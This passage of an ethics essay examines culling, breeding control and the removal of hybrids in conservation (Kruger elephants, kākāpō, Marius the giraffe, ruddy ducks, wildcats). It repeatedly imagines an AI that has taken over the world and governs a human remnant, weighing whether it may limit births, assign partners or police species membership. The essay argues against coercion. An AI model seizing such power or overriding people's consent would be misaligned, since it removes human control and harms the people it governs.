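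With only two populations, the study cannot isolate the cause. The founders at Pilanesberg had lost their families, probably watched them die, been moved to an unfamiliar place and grown up without elders. Shannon and colleagues say that early trauma and the lack of older teachers could both have played a part. Some separate evidence suggests that elders matter. *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* describes earlier playbacks at Amboseli, in which families with older matriarchs were better at telling the roars of male lions, which are more dangerous, from those of females.

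### Whether the park needed a ceiling

The figure of 7,000 elephants had little science behind it. Daily Maverick traces it to Salomon Joubert, a former Kruger director who favoured about one elephant per square mile, and calls it a "thumb-suck", South African slang for a guess. *Beware South Africans*, a letter from a supporter of culling published on krugerpark.co.za, says that 7,000 was a temporary target and not a measure of how many elephants the habitat could support. Whyte reports that holding elephants at about that number did not stop some plant species from declining.

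Managers had also helped to create the excess. From 1933 the park drilled boreholes and built dams, which helped elephants survive droughts and kept them feeding in places they would otherwise have left in the dry season. By 1995 there were 365 boreholes. SANParks now tries to influence where elephants go, without fixing how many there should be. By the 2015 survey it had closed all but 41 of the boreholes. It has also breached dams and removed some fences so that elephants could spread onto neighbouring land. In 2006 a scientific panel convened by the environment minister concluded that Kruger did not need a cull.

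Ferreira and colleagues found that growth had slowed to 4.2 per cent a year, from 6.5 per cent in the last years of culling. Their margin of error includes the old rate, and some elephants may have moved to neighbouring land. Conservation Action Trust's *Killing without counting* reports a steeper fall, from about 6 per cent to 2. Unless the 2015 survey missed many animals, that is hard to reconcile with SANParks's present figures, since going from 17,086 elephants in 2015 to even 28,000 ten years later would take growth of about 5 per cent a year.

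Closing boreholes also does harm, because cows have to walk further between water and good food, and more of their weaned calves die. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will still prefer this to a cull, but a utilitarian would want to know how many calves die and how.

A place can hold only a limited number of elephants. At high densities they can turn woodland into grassland, and most of South Africa's elephant areas are far smaller than Kruger. The South African government (2025) counted 89 areas with elephants, largely cut off from one another, where the animals cannot spread out as they can around Kruger. But carrying capacity, the number of animals a place can support, depends partly on what its managers want. Ecologists can estimate how many trees a thousand elephants will destroy, but people have to choose how many trees to keep and where to put the fence. *The Ethics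 of Managing Elephants* questions whether people may fence elephants in at all. It concludes that all four options it considers are ethically flawed, and that doing nothing while other species disappear is also wrong.

### Room and memory in a human remnant

An AI guarding a human remnant would have far more control over carrying capacity than Kruger's managers do. Park managers have to deal with farmers, towns and a national border, whereas an AI that had taken over the world could decide how much land, water and energy to leave to people. Suppose it gave them one valley, then said the valley could feed only 5,000. The figure might be accurate, but the AI could not use it to justify a limit on births unless it had also justified confining people to the valley.

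A guardian might answer that the rest of the land was needed for forests, other animals or other people. That could be a good reason, and there would be some limit on their numbers even if people had the whole Earth. But it is an argument about how to share land, which has to be settled before how many people there should be. A guardian that imposed a limit would also exclude the people best placed to find an alternative, and it would wrong them by controlling births without consent, as Denmark did in Greenland.

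Someone who rejects all killing for conservation would have opposed the Kruger cull regardless of its effect on the survivors. But what happened to the orphans is a reason for caution even for a guardian that accepts killing. People learn much more from their elders than elephants do, including language, trades, medicine and ways of settling disputes. Books could preserve some of this, but a guardian that removed the old and kept the young because they could still have children might destroy much of the rest. Preventing births for a long time could do similar damage more slowly, since the elders would survive with nobody to teach. A headcount would not reveal either loss. Pilanesberg's elephants, for example, had formed stable families and were breeding well when Shannon's team played them the calls.

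## Choosing which animals breed: the kākāpō and a giraffe in Copenhagen

Kruger's managers limited the number of elephants in the park but let the elephants find their own mates. Managers of very small or captive populations often choose the parents too. They try to spread breeding across every family line to slow the loss of genetic variety, so they have a reason to want offspring from some healthy animals and none from others.

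### Mean kinship

Zoos mostly choose which animals breed by mean kinship, an individual's average genetic relatedness to its whole population, itself included. *Pedigree analysis for the genetic management of group-living species* (Jiménez-Mena, Schad and colleagues, 2016) defines the kinship of two animals as the probability that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. An animal with low mean kinship has few close relatives, so its gene variants are probably uncommon in the population.

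Full siblings whose parents are unrelated have a kinship of 0.25. If one copy of a gene is drawn at random from each sibling, there is a 1 in 2 chance that both came from the same parent, and then a 1 in 2 chance that both came from the same one of that parent's two copies. Half-siblings share only one parent, so their kinship is 0.125. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5 if its parents were unrelated, because two random draws from its own pair of copies pick the same copy half the time.

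Imagine a herd of five. Ash and Birch are brothers, and Cedar is their full sister. Elm is their half-brother through their father. Fern, a female, is unrelated to the others. The parents are all dead, and none of them were related to each other.

| Animal | Kinship with self and the other four | Mean kinship |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch and Cedar (each) | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0 = 1.125 | 0.225 |
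| Elm | 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.875 | 0.175 |
| Fern | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.1 |

Managers give breeding priority to the animals with the lowest scores, so they would pair Fern with Elm first. They would choose Elm over Ash because the variants Elm inherited from his mother exist nowhere else in the herd, while Ash's brother and sister carry many of the same variants as he does. Ash is no more closely related to Fern than Elm is, and a calf from Ash and Fern would be just as healthy. If the zoo has no room for more animals and needs only one breeding male, Ash and Birch are surplus.

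The average of the five scores is 0.19. Subtracting it from one gives a gene diversity of 0.81, which means the herd has kept about 81 per cent of the variety in the population its founders came from. If Ash died, the herd would be slightly better off by this measure. Its gene diversity would rise to 0.8125 because the remaining family lines would be more evenly balanced, although his death would add no genes to the herd.

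Ash's and Fern's positions could change quickly, however, without any change in the animals themselves. If a disease killed Birch and Cedar, Ash and his half-brother Elm would both score 0.208 and be equally good mates for Fern. If two of Fern's full sisters arrived from another zoo, her score would be 0.143 and Elm's 0.125, so Elm would replace her at the top of the list.

Ballou and Lacy proposed the method in the 1990s and found that it preserved more genetic variety than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding, according to *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*, a study of Cleveland Bay horses. Experiments with fruit flies gave the same result. Simply avoiding inbreeding can fail badly. In *Optimizing mating strategies to maximize genetic diversity in the mhorr gazelle*, which compared ways of pairing a critically endangered gazelle,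 most of the strategies that gave each animal its least related mate did best at first and worst in the long run, because so many of the calves were siblings or half-siblings.

The scores are only as reliable as the family records. Jiménez-Mena and colleagues applied the method to 67 captive Texas blind cave salamanders, most of them descended from two animals. Ten salamanders in Dallas came from six other founders and scored 0.02, against 0.34 to 0.37 for the rest, so they had priority for breeding. But nobody had recorded how the Dallas group had bred over the years, so its members may be more closely related, and less valuable for breeding, than the score implies.

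### Bringing back the kākāpō

Intensive management has increased the population of the kākāpō, a flightless, nocturnal parrot found only in New Zealand. Cats, rats and stoats brought in by people had driven it close to extinction, and in 1995 only 51 birds remained, 31 of them males. There were 84 in 2002, according to RNZ's *A clifftop rescue adds to kākāpō chick numbers* (2026). The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026) gives the total on 1 September 2026 as 325, after 90 chicks from that year's season had reached 150 days of age. It may have been 75 years since there were last more than 300.

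Managers moved the birds to small islands without introduced predators, and the species now breeds on three of them. Every bird wears a radio transmitter. Managers cannot decide when the birds breed, because kākāpō breed only every two to four years, when rimu trees fruit heavily. They can provide extra food, which helps mothers feed their chicks when the fruit fails to ripen, as it did on one island in 2026. They also move eggs between nests, hatch some in incubators and rear weak chicks by hand.

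Choosing the parents is harder because females normally choose among males that gather and call to attract them. Managers can influence which birds mate by deciding which island each bird lives on. They have also used artificial insemination, which lets a male father chicks with a female who didn't choose him. RSE Magazine's *90 poussins en une seule fois* (2026) describes targeted pairings meant to stabilise the species' low genetic variety. All but one of the founders came from Rakiura (Stewart Island), so the remaining founder's descendants probably have genetic variants that few other birds carry.

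The Department of Conservation links the kākāpō's low genetic variety to infertility and poor hatching. In 2026, 79 females laid 258 eggs, of which 106 (about 41 per cent) hatched, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Delight as kākāpō population soars to 325* (2026). Of the 106 chicks, 90 survived to independence, so most losses came before hatching. Inbreeding would be expected to cause such losses, but eggs also fail for other reasons, and there is no outbred kākāpō population for comparison.

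Only 48 females produced living chicks that season, and 32 males fathered them. Even if all 80 parents had contributed equally, the season's effective population size would have been only about 77. Birds that failed in 2026 may breed in later seasons, so the true figure could be higher.

The programme shows how much effort people will spend on one member of a rare species. In 2026 two of its staff tunnelled through the back of a clifftop nest, above a 60-metre drop, to find out whether it held a chick. They found one and turned the hole into a safe exit. Callicott quoted Hardin's view that spectacular rescues make sense only when individuals are scarce, and on that view the tunnel was a good use of the staff's time.

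As numbers grow, managers are giving individual birds less attention. The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō breeding season officially underway* (2026) announced plans to leave more eggs in their nests, reduce feeding and prioritise checks on genetically valuable eggs and chicks. An egg's chance of help therefore depends partly on its pedigree. The programme also plans to leave some chicks unnamed. Ngāi Tahu, the Māori people who run the recovery work with the department, want this to mark the birds' return to their natural ways. A holist could see that as success, because the species would no longer need anyone to look after each member. An individualist could also welcome the change because it means less handling, but would add that unnamed chicks can suffer just as much.

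### Why Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius

Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy male giraffe aged 18 months, on 9 February 2014. Staff dissected him in front of a crowd that included children and fed the meat to the zoo's lions. In *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*, Smith (2014) reports that Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, said Marius's genes were already well represented in the European breeding programme, so it did not want him to breed. The zoo had no place for him in its own herd, and the programme had agreed to his death.

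Wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands offered to take Marius, and a private buyer offered 500,000 euros for him. According to BBC News' *Why did Copenhagen Zoo kill its giraffe?*, Holst turned down Yorkshire Wildlife Park because Marius's older brother already lived there and the space would suit a "genetically more valuable giraffe". The park belonged to the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA), which coordinates the breeding programmes and supported the killing.

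The zoo had a different reason for refusing offers from outside EAZA. A spokesman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy* said that member zoos govern their animals but do not own them, so they cannot sell them to anyone who does not follow the same rules. EAZA worried that an animal sent elsewhere might end up in a circus or a private collection. Holst also rejected castration, because Marius would still have occupied a place that a giraffe with rarer genes could use. He said that contraceptives harm giraffes' internal organs.

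Mean kinship can help a zoo decide whether Marius should father calves, but not whether he should live. Castration would have removed the risk of inbreeding, so the case for killing him depended on space, which is a real constraint because giraffe houses are expensive. But the Yorkshire park was willing to use its own space for Marius. Refusing its offer could help the breeding programme only if another giraffe needed the place and would get it.

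Holst compared the programme to deer parks, where managers cull deer to keep the herd healthy. The comparison does not fit Leopold's argument for hunting well, because no ecosystem depended on killing Marius. As with the monk seals, the expected benefit was to a population of the animal's own species. Dorf on Law's *The Death of a Giraffe* (2014) objects that the zoo killed Marius against his own good because he was not a useful carrier of giraffe DNA.

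### Surplus animals

An animal is surplus when it is not needed under the plan for its population and nobody in the programme has room to keep it. *No Room at the Zoo* (Browning 2018) lists several ways this happens. Where one male mates with many females, most sons are surplus. So are animals from well-represented families and animals too old to breed, including those that have already bred as planned. All of these animals may be healthy.

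Zoos can also use the label to decide which animals to kill. The Copenhagen Post's *Baby giraffe born at the Copenhagen Zoo could meet the same fate* (2016) reports that when another giraffe was born in 2016, Copenhagen Zoo said it would look for a place elsewhere once the calf was two and kill it if it found none. In BBC News' *How many healthy animals do zoos put down?*, the British zoo director Simon Tonge imagines two sick animals that could both recover with a year or more of veterinary care. If the zoo lacks the time and money to treat both, it puts down the one that matters less to the breeding programme.

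EAZA's executive director estimated that European zoos killed between 3,000 and 5,000 animals a year for management reasons. The estimate included animals as small as tadpoles, and she thought the number of larger animals was below a few hundred. Copenhagen Zoo killed about 20 to 30 of these animals a year. According to Science News' *Why was Marius, the euthanized giraffe, ever born?*, Holst told the New York Times in 2012 that they occasionally included chimpanzees. American zoos usually prevent surplus births with contraception.

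Zoo staff often describe the practice in terms of the group. *Individuals Matter*, an analysis of arguments for and against zoos, found that defenders consistently spoke of animals as parts of genetic lines or species when they justified conservation breeding, but the same zoos treated animals as individuals in their welfare work.

### Whether managed populations need planned deaths

Using contraception instead of killing has its own drawbacks. Browning notes that females kept on it too long may have trouble breeding later and may face a higher risk of cancer, and that animals kept from breeding lose the chance to court, mate and raise young. *The Role of Management Euthanasia in Population Sustainability and Animal Welfare*, a conference abstract about American zoos, cites emerging data that populations might be healthier if animals bred more regularly. Where space is short, more births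 would mean more deaths. The abstract suggests that culling could help keep a population fertile, genetically varied and balanced in age, and could preserve skills such as rearing young.

Marcus Clauss and colleagues took this position in *Zoos must embrace animal death for education and conservation*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. According to a University of Zurich release about the article, one German zoo can supply up to 30 per cent of its carnivores' meat from its own animals, and zoos have a duty to teach visitors about death. Holst had made a similar argument in 2014, accusing many zoos of telling a Disney story in which animals never die (Dell'Amore, 2014).

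Dag Encke, who co-wrote the article, was the director of Nuremberg Zoo, which killed 12 healthy Guinea baboons in July 2025. The group had grown to more than 40 in an enclosure meant for 25 adults and their young, and the crowding led to fights. The zoo said that it had looked for other homes and that contraception had not solved the problem. The case for killing the baboons, unlike the case for killing Marius, rested mainly on the welfare of the remaining animals. But the zoo had built the enclosure and let the group outgrow it. As with Kruger's boreholes, managers who help cause a surplus have a weaker excuse for killing the extra animals.

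Browning had already challenged the view behind such programmes, that a painless death does an animal no harm. She argues that death harms a healthy animal by taking away the good experiences it would otherwise have had, so a zoo needs a large benefit to justify it. She also rejects Lacy's defence from the 1990s that culling one animal allows another to live, because creating a new animal does not make up for the future the culled animal loses. Browning accepts that the needs of a threatened species will sometimes outweigh the harm, and that some surplus animals face lives so poor that death may be better for them.

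Her argument makes killing harder to justify, but it doesn't address the strongest defence of breeding plans, that the line declines without them. If managers let the most successful families take over, later generations will carry more inherited disease and may die out. A holist would object to losing the line itself, and an individualist can object that the later animals would be born sick. For a species as rare as the kākāpō, this is a good reason to influence which birds breed, even if the rise from 51 birds to 325 owes much to safe islands and careful nursing.

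The defence has limits. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* (Chargé, Teplitsky and colleagues, 2014) points out that current methods only slow genetic change in captivity. Over generations, animals also adapt to life with keepers and without predators, and females that never choose a mate may get worse at choosing. The defence also supports controlling births much more than killing. Ash could have lived out his life without fathering a calf, and the herd might have needed him if disease had struck his siblings.

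### Assigned partners and surplus people

A guardian could calculate mean kinship for a human remnant as zoos do for giraffes, since people inherit genes in the same way. Planners have already worked out breeding rules for the crew of an imagined generation ship, a spacecraft whose crew would live and die during the voyage. If the five animals in the example were people, the guardian would want Fern to have children with Elm and would have no need for Ash.

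Animals also refuse their assigned partners. Chargé and colleagues mention pairs that fail to breed because they are incompatible, and pairs in which one mate injures or kills the other. A giraffe can reject only the mate in front of it, but Fern could reject either Elm or the whole plan, perhaps because she wanted no children or denied that anyone was entitled to decide this for her. The guardian would then have to persuade her, trick her as Plato's rulers tricked their citizens with a rigged lottery, or force her. Rejecting Elm might even help the species, because some biologists think females choose mates whose genes suit theirs, though Chargé and colleagues find too little evidence for this to base a breeding programme on it.

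A guardian would be under the most pressure to override the wishes of the people with the rarest genes. If Fern died childless, the gene diversity of the group would fall from 0.81 to 0.73, whereas Ash's death would not lower it. If the guardian acted on this measure, Fern would lose control over her own life, and Ash might lose his children, his medical care or his life. If the guardian copied the zoos' list of surplus animals, older people would join Ash on it as soon as they could no longer have children.

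Most people believe that a person's basic claims do not depend on who else is alive. Ash's right to live should be the same before and after his siblings die, and if a new arrival turns out to be Fern's sister, neither should lose any claim. Someone who thinks animals have such rights will say the same about Marius. Those who accept the zoo's decision but reject a human version can point out that people can refuse a plan, although infants cannot.

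Rare genes can still matter without settling what may be done to the person who carries them. A blood bank may call a donor with a rare blood type more often than other donors, and she may feel a stronger duty to give, but it cannot take her blood if she says no. A guardian could likewise tell people how closely related they are, explain the risks and ask for volunteers. Artificial insemination would let Fern and Elm have a child without living together, so the guardian would not need to assign partners. If Fern still refused, her variants would be lost when she died, and a guardian that respected her refusal would have to accept that loss.

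## Removing hybrids to keep a species distinct: ruddy ducks and wildcats

In planning breeding for kākāpō and giraffes, conservationists took for granted which animals belonged to the species. When two species begin to interbreed, they have to decide this first, and may then kill or sterilise animals because of their ancestry. They may do so even if the animals are healthy, fertile and harmless to every individual they meet.

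### Shooting ducks in Britain to protect a duck in Spain

The ruddy duck is a North American species. Henderson's *Control of Ruddy Ducks in the UK* traces the British population to four males and three females imported in the 1940s. Some of their descendants escaped from wildfowl collections and began breeding in the wild in 1960, and by 2000 there were about 6,000. A few reached Spain, home to western Europe's only white-headed ducks. According to the GB Non-native Species Secretariat's *Ruddy Duck Project*, Spanish conservationists had raised that population from 22 birds in the 1970s to around 2,000.

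Ruddy ducks and white-headed ducks mate readily and their hybrids are fertile, so ruddy duck genes can spread further into the white-headed population with each generation. This can end in genetic swamping, in which a common species' genome replaces that of a rare relative. Spain had culled 69 hybrids by 2013, according to the GB Non-native Species Secretariat's risk assessment *Oxyura jamaicensis*. But ruddy ducks kept arriving, most of them probably from Britain.

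The Wildfowl & Wetlands Trust, which had helped introduce the ruddy duck, began testing ways to control it in 1993. Government researchers later compared shooting, trapping and oiling eggs, and found that shooting worked best. An eradication campaign ran across the United Kingdom from 2005 to 2011. Espèces exotiques envahissantes' *Programme d’éradication de l’Érismature rousse au Royaume-Uni* (2023) puts its budget at £3.3 million, about half of it from the European Union, and describes a full-time team of ten.

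In winter about 80 per cent of the ducks gathered at 25 sites, where the team shot them from boats. Between April and June the team used quieter rifles, played the male's display call to attract birds, and tried to shoot adult females before their ducklings hatched. Landowners had to agree to each visit, and Henderson mentions hostility from some birdwatchers and nature reserve staff.

Shooters killed 134 ducks in the first trials, 5,065 between 1999 and 2005, 7,100 in the main campaign and 124 in the two years after it. The total of 12,423 was roughly twice the peak population because the survivors went on breeding. The French account gives a total of 12,557, apparently because someone counted the first 134 twice. The main campaign cost about £465 per duck killed. By 2014 each remaining bird was costing £2,400, according to Animal Aid's *Government’s wildlife massacre continues* (2014),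 because the team had to search the whole country for a few dozen ducks. Official records of the cull, published as *Eradication England*, also include an estimate of how many ducks the shooters wounded and left behind.

Britain has almost eradicated the ruddy duck. Government experts put the population at 11 in November 2024 and considered it functionally extinct, meaning too small to sustain itself, according to *Expert Meeting on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), published under the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty. The last confirmed breeding was in 2021. The Convention had aimed to eradicate the species from all of Europe by 2025, but its experts conceded that some countries would miss the date. WWT's *Eradication of the Ruddy Duck Oxyura jamaicensis in the Western Palaearctic* (2023) estimated that at most 200 remained in Europe, more than half of them in the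 Netherlands.

The cull probably did protect the white-headed duck. Spain recorded more than 186 ruddy ducks between 1991 and 2013 but only two between late 2019 and mid-2023. Geneticists found one hybrid among 211 samples from France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although that is weak evidence about Spain, where the white-headed ducks live. The French biodiversity agency's leaflet *The ruddy duck in Europe, a threat to the white-headed duck* lists the loss of wetlands as the other main threat, and shooting ruddy ducks does nothing about that.

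The team shot the British ruddy ducks because some of them, or their offspring, might reach Spain and mate with white-headed ducks there. Few can ever have met a white-headed duck. Of the 35 birds ringed in Britain and recovered by the time of Henderson's presentation, only six had travelled more than 100 kilometres. Any that did reach Spain would have harmed no individual white-headed duck, except perhaps by competing with it for food and space. NOAA's first reason for acting against the monk seal KE18, by contrast, was that the seal was injuring pups.

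Animal Aid, a British animal rights group, said the ducks had been sentenced to death "in the name of blood purity" and pointed out that the hybrids were healthy. It also complained that the task force advising the government had no animal welfare member. Conservation charities such as the RSPB supported the cull, arguing that the white-headed duck might otherwise disappear. But when a species is disappearing through interbreeding, saving it and keeping it pure are much the same task, so the risk of extinction did not fully answer the charge about blood purity.

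### Deciding which cats are wildcats

Scotland's wildcats have interbred with domestic cats so much that conservationists had to decide what they were trying to save. *Distinguishing the victim from the threat* tested 295 wild-living and captive cats at 35 points in the genome where wildcats and domestic cats tend to differ. The wild-living cats formed a hybrid swarm, a population whose ancestry ranges continuously from mostly wildcat to mostly domestic. The captive wildcats fell near the wildcat end of that range.

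A cat's genetic score is roughly the share of its ancestry that comes from wildcats. A cross between a pure wildcat and a domestic cat should score 50 per cent, and that animal's kittens with another pure wildcat about 75 per cent, which is around where Scottish conservationists have set the pass mark. But each kitten gets a random half of its hybrid parent's genes, so two kittens from the same litter could fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Even if all 35 markers were perfectly reliable and inherited independently, about a third of such kittens would score below 71 or above 79 per cent.

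Conservationists also score the coat, looking for features such as a thick tail with a blunt black tip. But after generations of interbreeding, a cat can inherit a wildcat's coat without much of the rest of the wildcat genome. *Distinguishing the victim from the threat* therefore recommends using both scores where possible, and urges Scottish conservationists to define clearly what counts as a wildcat.

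The scores help to determine what happens to a cat. Conservationists trap hybrids and stray domestic cats, neuter and vaccinate them, and release them. A neutered cat can no longer have kittens but is otherwise free to live as before, and vaccination may leave it better off. Cats that pass can join the breeding programme. Conservationists have released their young in the Cairngorms, a mountain area in the Highlands, since 2023, four years after the wildcat was declared functionally extinct in Britain. By the end of 2025, they had released 46, according to BIAZA's *18 more wildcats released into the Cairngorms as new population takes hold*. The released females had 24 known kittens in 2024, and in June 2026 they bred for a third year running, according to Saving Wildcats' *Wild kittens born to released females for third year in a row* (2026).

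Scotland's captive breeding programme has no pure wildcats left. *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information* reports that the captive cats have an average of 18 per cent domestic ancestry. Spanish managers would cull a duck with that much ruddy duck ancestry as a hybrid, because Spain still has purer white-headed ducks to protect, but Scotland is using cats with the same share of domestic ancestry to found its restored population. The amount of mixing that managers accept therefore depends on which animals remain as well as on the individual animal's ancestry.

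The same work found that almost all of the wildcat genome survives, scattered among different captive cats. Breeders could in principle identify the wildcat DNA in each cat and choose pairs that would bring the scattered stretches back together. They would then select parents for ancestry as well as low relatedness, and so reject more healthy cats.

Mixing on this scale is not inevitable. In *Low rates of hybridization between European wildcats and domestic cats*, Steyer, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,071 samples from Germany and Luxembourg, where domestic cats also vastly outnumber wildcats, and classed only 3.5 per cent of the wildcats as hybrids. One plausible explanation is that wildcats usually mate with other wildcats when they can find them. If so, protecting enough wildcats early would have made much of the neutering in Scotland unnecessary.

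### Why a distinct species might matter

One argument for keeping species apart is that each has a set of traits suited to its way of life. The genes behind those traits may survive among hybrids without any one animal having the whole set. Mixing can also be hard to undo once every animal is a hybrid. An individualist can accept this argument if the hybrids' descendants would be less able to survive.

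Sometimes, though, the hybrids do better. Mallards introduced to New Zealand crossed with the native grey duck. *Anthropogenic Hybridization Contributes to the Naturalization of Introduced Domestic Mallards* found that only about 9 per cent of the ducks sampled were pure grey ducks. The mallards had gained grey duck genes, which probably helped them to spread, and the mixed population now seems better able to cope with future change than the pure grey ducks. The study still gives priority to conserving the grey duck.

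Its recommendation makes most sense under a second argument, that losing a lineage is bad in itself. Rolston's view that extinction stops a historical flow applies here, although the lineage merges into another one. Interbreeding tests holism even more clearly than Stepanenko's case of a sterilised species, because a species can end this way even if every animal lives a full life and leaves descendants.

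Another argument is that people caused the mixing and so ought to undo it. *The dimensions of evolutionary potential in biological conservation* suggests that this may explain why conservationists have taken more drastic measures against ruddy ducks than against other hybridising birds, since people carried the ducks to a new continent. Human responsibility is a good reason for people to pay for a remedy, but a weaker reason for killing the ducks, which did not choose to come.

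### Why the boundary might not matter so much

Ruddy and white-headed ducks can produce fertile young together, so under a strict interbreeding definition they might count as one species. Biologists separate them because they evolved on different continents and differ in appearance and genes. Those differences are real and the separation is reasonable, but it is still a judgement, and much of the case for the cull depends on it. A boundary can be partly conventional and still useful, like the one between childhood and adulthood. The objection that the species boundary is partly conventional is strongest when the boundary is used to justify treating two very similar animals differently.

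Hybrids feel pain and hunger like other animals, so an individualist who thinks it wrong to shoot a white-headed duck has no reason to think it less wrong to shoot a hybrid.

The red wolf shows both the appeal of keeping a species distinct and the difficulty of deciding where its boundary lies. Conservationists reintroduced red wolves to North Carolina in 1987, and some mated with coyotes that had spread into the area. Managers there sterilise coyotes but leave the glands that make sex hormones, so that pairs keep defending their territory against fertile coyotes until wolves can take it over. This is far gentler than a cull, but it could not prevent the wolves' decline, because people kept shooting them and hitting them with cars. Some geneticists think the red wolf itself descends from crosses between grey wolves and coyotes, although a panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2019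 that it is a valid species.

By the early 1990s only about 20 to 30 Florida panthers remained, and inbreeding had left many with heart defects, undescended testicles or poor sperm. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas to breed with them, although taxonomists then classed the Texas pumas as a different subspecies. Five of the females bred. Their mixed kittens survived better than other kittens, the defects became less common, and the population has since grown to between 120 and 230. Biologists call this genetic rescue. Protected land and road underpasses also helped the population grow.

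Insisting on a pure Florida panther might have meant losing it altogether. The release of Texas pumas also restored an old connection, since the two populations had interbred until people wiped out the animals living between them. Managers limited the mixing by removing the surviving Texas females a few years later. A defender of distinct species can therefore consistently welcome a few newcomers from a close relative while opposing thousands from a distant one. She cannot treat purity as the goal, though, because the panther survived by interbreeding with Texas pumas.

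### Testing who is human

A guardian that protected *Homo sapiens* as a biological type would need something like the wildcat score. It would have to choose a reference sample of people, measure how far everyone else differed from it, and set a pass mark. No sample would be pure, since most people with ancestry from outside Africa have around 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. If the guardian drew its sample mainly from one part of the world, people from elsewhere and people of mixed descent would tend to score lower, although they are equally human.

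Governments have applied similar ancestry tests to people. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 forbade white people to marry anyone who was not white, and defined a white person as someone with no trace of other ancestry. It made an exception for people with one-sixteenth or less Native American ancestry, largely because prominent families claimed descent from Pocahontas. Human races are not species, and no biological lineage was at risk, so a conservationist can fairly reject the comparison with ducks. The exception is still relevant because the people who wrote the test adjusted it so that they would count as white.

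Edited genomes would give a guardian a more plausible biological reason to intervene. If some members of a human remnant had inherited edited genes and had children with people who had not, the edits could spread until everyone carried them. A guardian that saw this as swamping could sterilise the carriers or keep the groups apart, as managers do with cats and ducks. Implants don't pass to children, so they don't threaten a lineage, but a guardian attached to a particular kind of body might still object to them. The same attachment might lead another guardian to redesign everyone to its taste.

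The best argument for such a policy is caution. An edit might have a hidden fault, and if everyone carried it, a single disease could threaten them all. That risk is a reason to test edits, store unedited cells and perhaps ask some families to remain unedited, but it doesn't require controlling who has children with whom. In a badly inbred remnant, caution could even favor bringing in new genes, which the people might need, as the panthers did.

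A guardian that protected persons would not need a test of species membership. It would have to decide who counts as a person, which is difficult in some cases, but nobody would lose protection because of their parents or their choice of partner. If people gradually and willingly changed until biologists classified them as another species, the guardian would have no reason to stop them.

This difference creates a problem for the ordinary view that animals may be sacrificed in ways that people may not. Defenders of that view protect infants and severely disabled people by appealing to their membership of the human species. Once someone with power over the remnant can decide who belongs to the species, that appeal protects only the people they accept as members. Defenders could avoid the problem by counting anyone born to human parents as human, whatever their genes. But they would then be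 relying on family and community, as Callicott's later theory does, and their view would not support a guardian that tries to preserve the biological type.

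## Compassionate conservation and the case against sacrificing individuals

Conservationists killed Marius the giraffe, thousands of British ruddy ducks and whole families of Kruger elephants, although hardly any of these animals had hurt anyone. Compassionate conservation, a movement that took shape in the 2010s, rejects harming individual animals as a routine means of protecting species. Its best-known statement is *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (2018), by Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues.

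Wallach and colleagues blame three habits of thought for the killing. Instrumentalism is valuing animals for their usefulness, collectivism is putting the group before its members, and nativism is favouring species that evolved in a place over those that people brought there. Against instrumentalism, they point out that a carpenter is useful too, but nobody thinks her usefulness is all that matters about her. They reason from the respect people owe one another to the respect they owe animals, whereas the parity argument starts with what people may do to animals and draws conclusions about what a guardian may do to people.

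### The four principles

"First, do no harm" comes from medical ethics and means that conservationists should question the urge to intervene, since doing nothing is sometimes better than doing damage. "Individuals matter" means that an animal has value apart from its place in a population, so a zoo could not decide whether Marius should live by looking at his relatives. "Inclusivity" extends this value to all wildlife, rare or common, native or introduced. "Peaceful coexistence" means that people in conflict with animals should first examine their own conduct. These principles can conflict. Closing Kruger's boreholes corrects a human mistake, but more calves die when their mothers have to walk further for water.

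Wallach and colleagues base the principles on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. On this view, a compassionate person doesn't cause suffering on purpose without good reason. The principles are therefore aims, and they don't specify how good the reason has to be. Even so, conservationists would have to rethink killing predators to save prey, killing introduced animals to save native ones, killing animals to study them, funding conservation with trophy hunts, and breeding animals in zoos.

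Part of the case against sacrificing individuals is that killing them often fails. Wallach and colleagues report that 68 per cent of Australian culling programmes aimed at medium-sized and large mammals did not monitor the target animals or the species they were supposed to help. In Canada, more than 1,000 wolves were shot or poisoned between 2005 and 2014 to protect woodland caribou, although extractive industries were the main threat.

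Their best example is Middle Island, off the Australian state of Victoria, where foxes had reduced a penguin colony from 600 birds to ten in five years. Killing foxes didn't help, because others walked across at low tide. In 2006 managers brought in sheepdogs to guard the colony, fox attacks stopped, and by 2017 there were more than 100 penguins. The example shows that managers can give up on non-lethal methods too early. But because the island is small enough for dogs to guard, it is little evidence about how to protect animals scattered across a continent.

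### When refusing to kill costs more lives

In *Deconstructing compassionate conservation*, Hayward, Callen and colleagues (2019) object that people who refuse to kill one animal are choosing the deaths of many others. Cats and foxes that people brought to Australia kill millions of native animals every day, they write, and sparing these predators means accepting those deaths and eventually the extinction of many species. If Britain stopped controlling grey squirrels, a North American species, its native red squirrels would probably disappear.

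For Australia, Wallach and colleagues propose relying on dingoes instead of poison to control foxes and cats. The poison also kills dingoes, which are native, and where dingoes are common there are fewer foxes and cats and more small mammals survive. Hayward and colleagues reply that this plan replaces poisoning by people with killing and intimidation by dingoes. An animal gains nothing from being killed by a dingo, and they argue that professional shooters and trappers almost always kill more humanely than predators do. Their objection shows that the plan would cause harm, but it might still leave fewer animals suffering.

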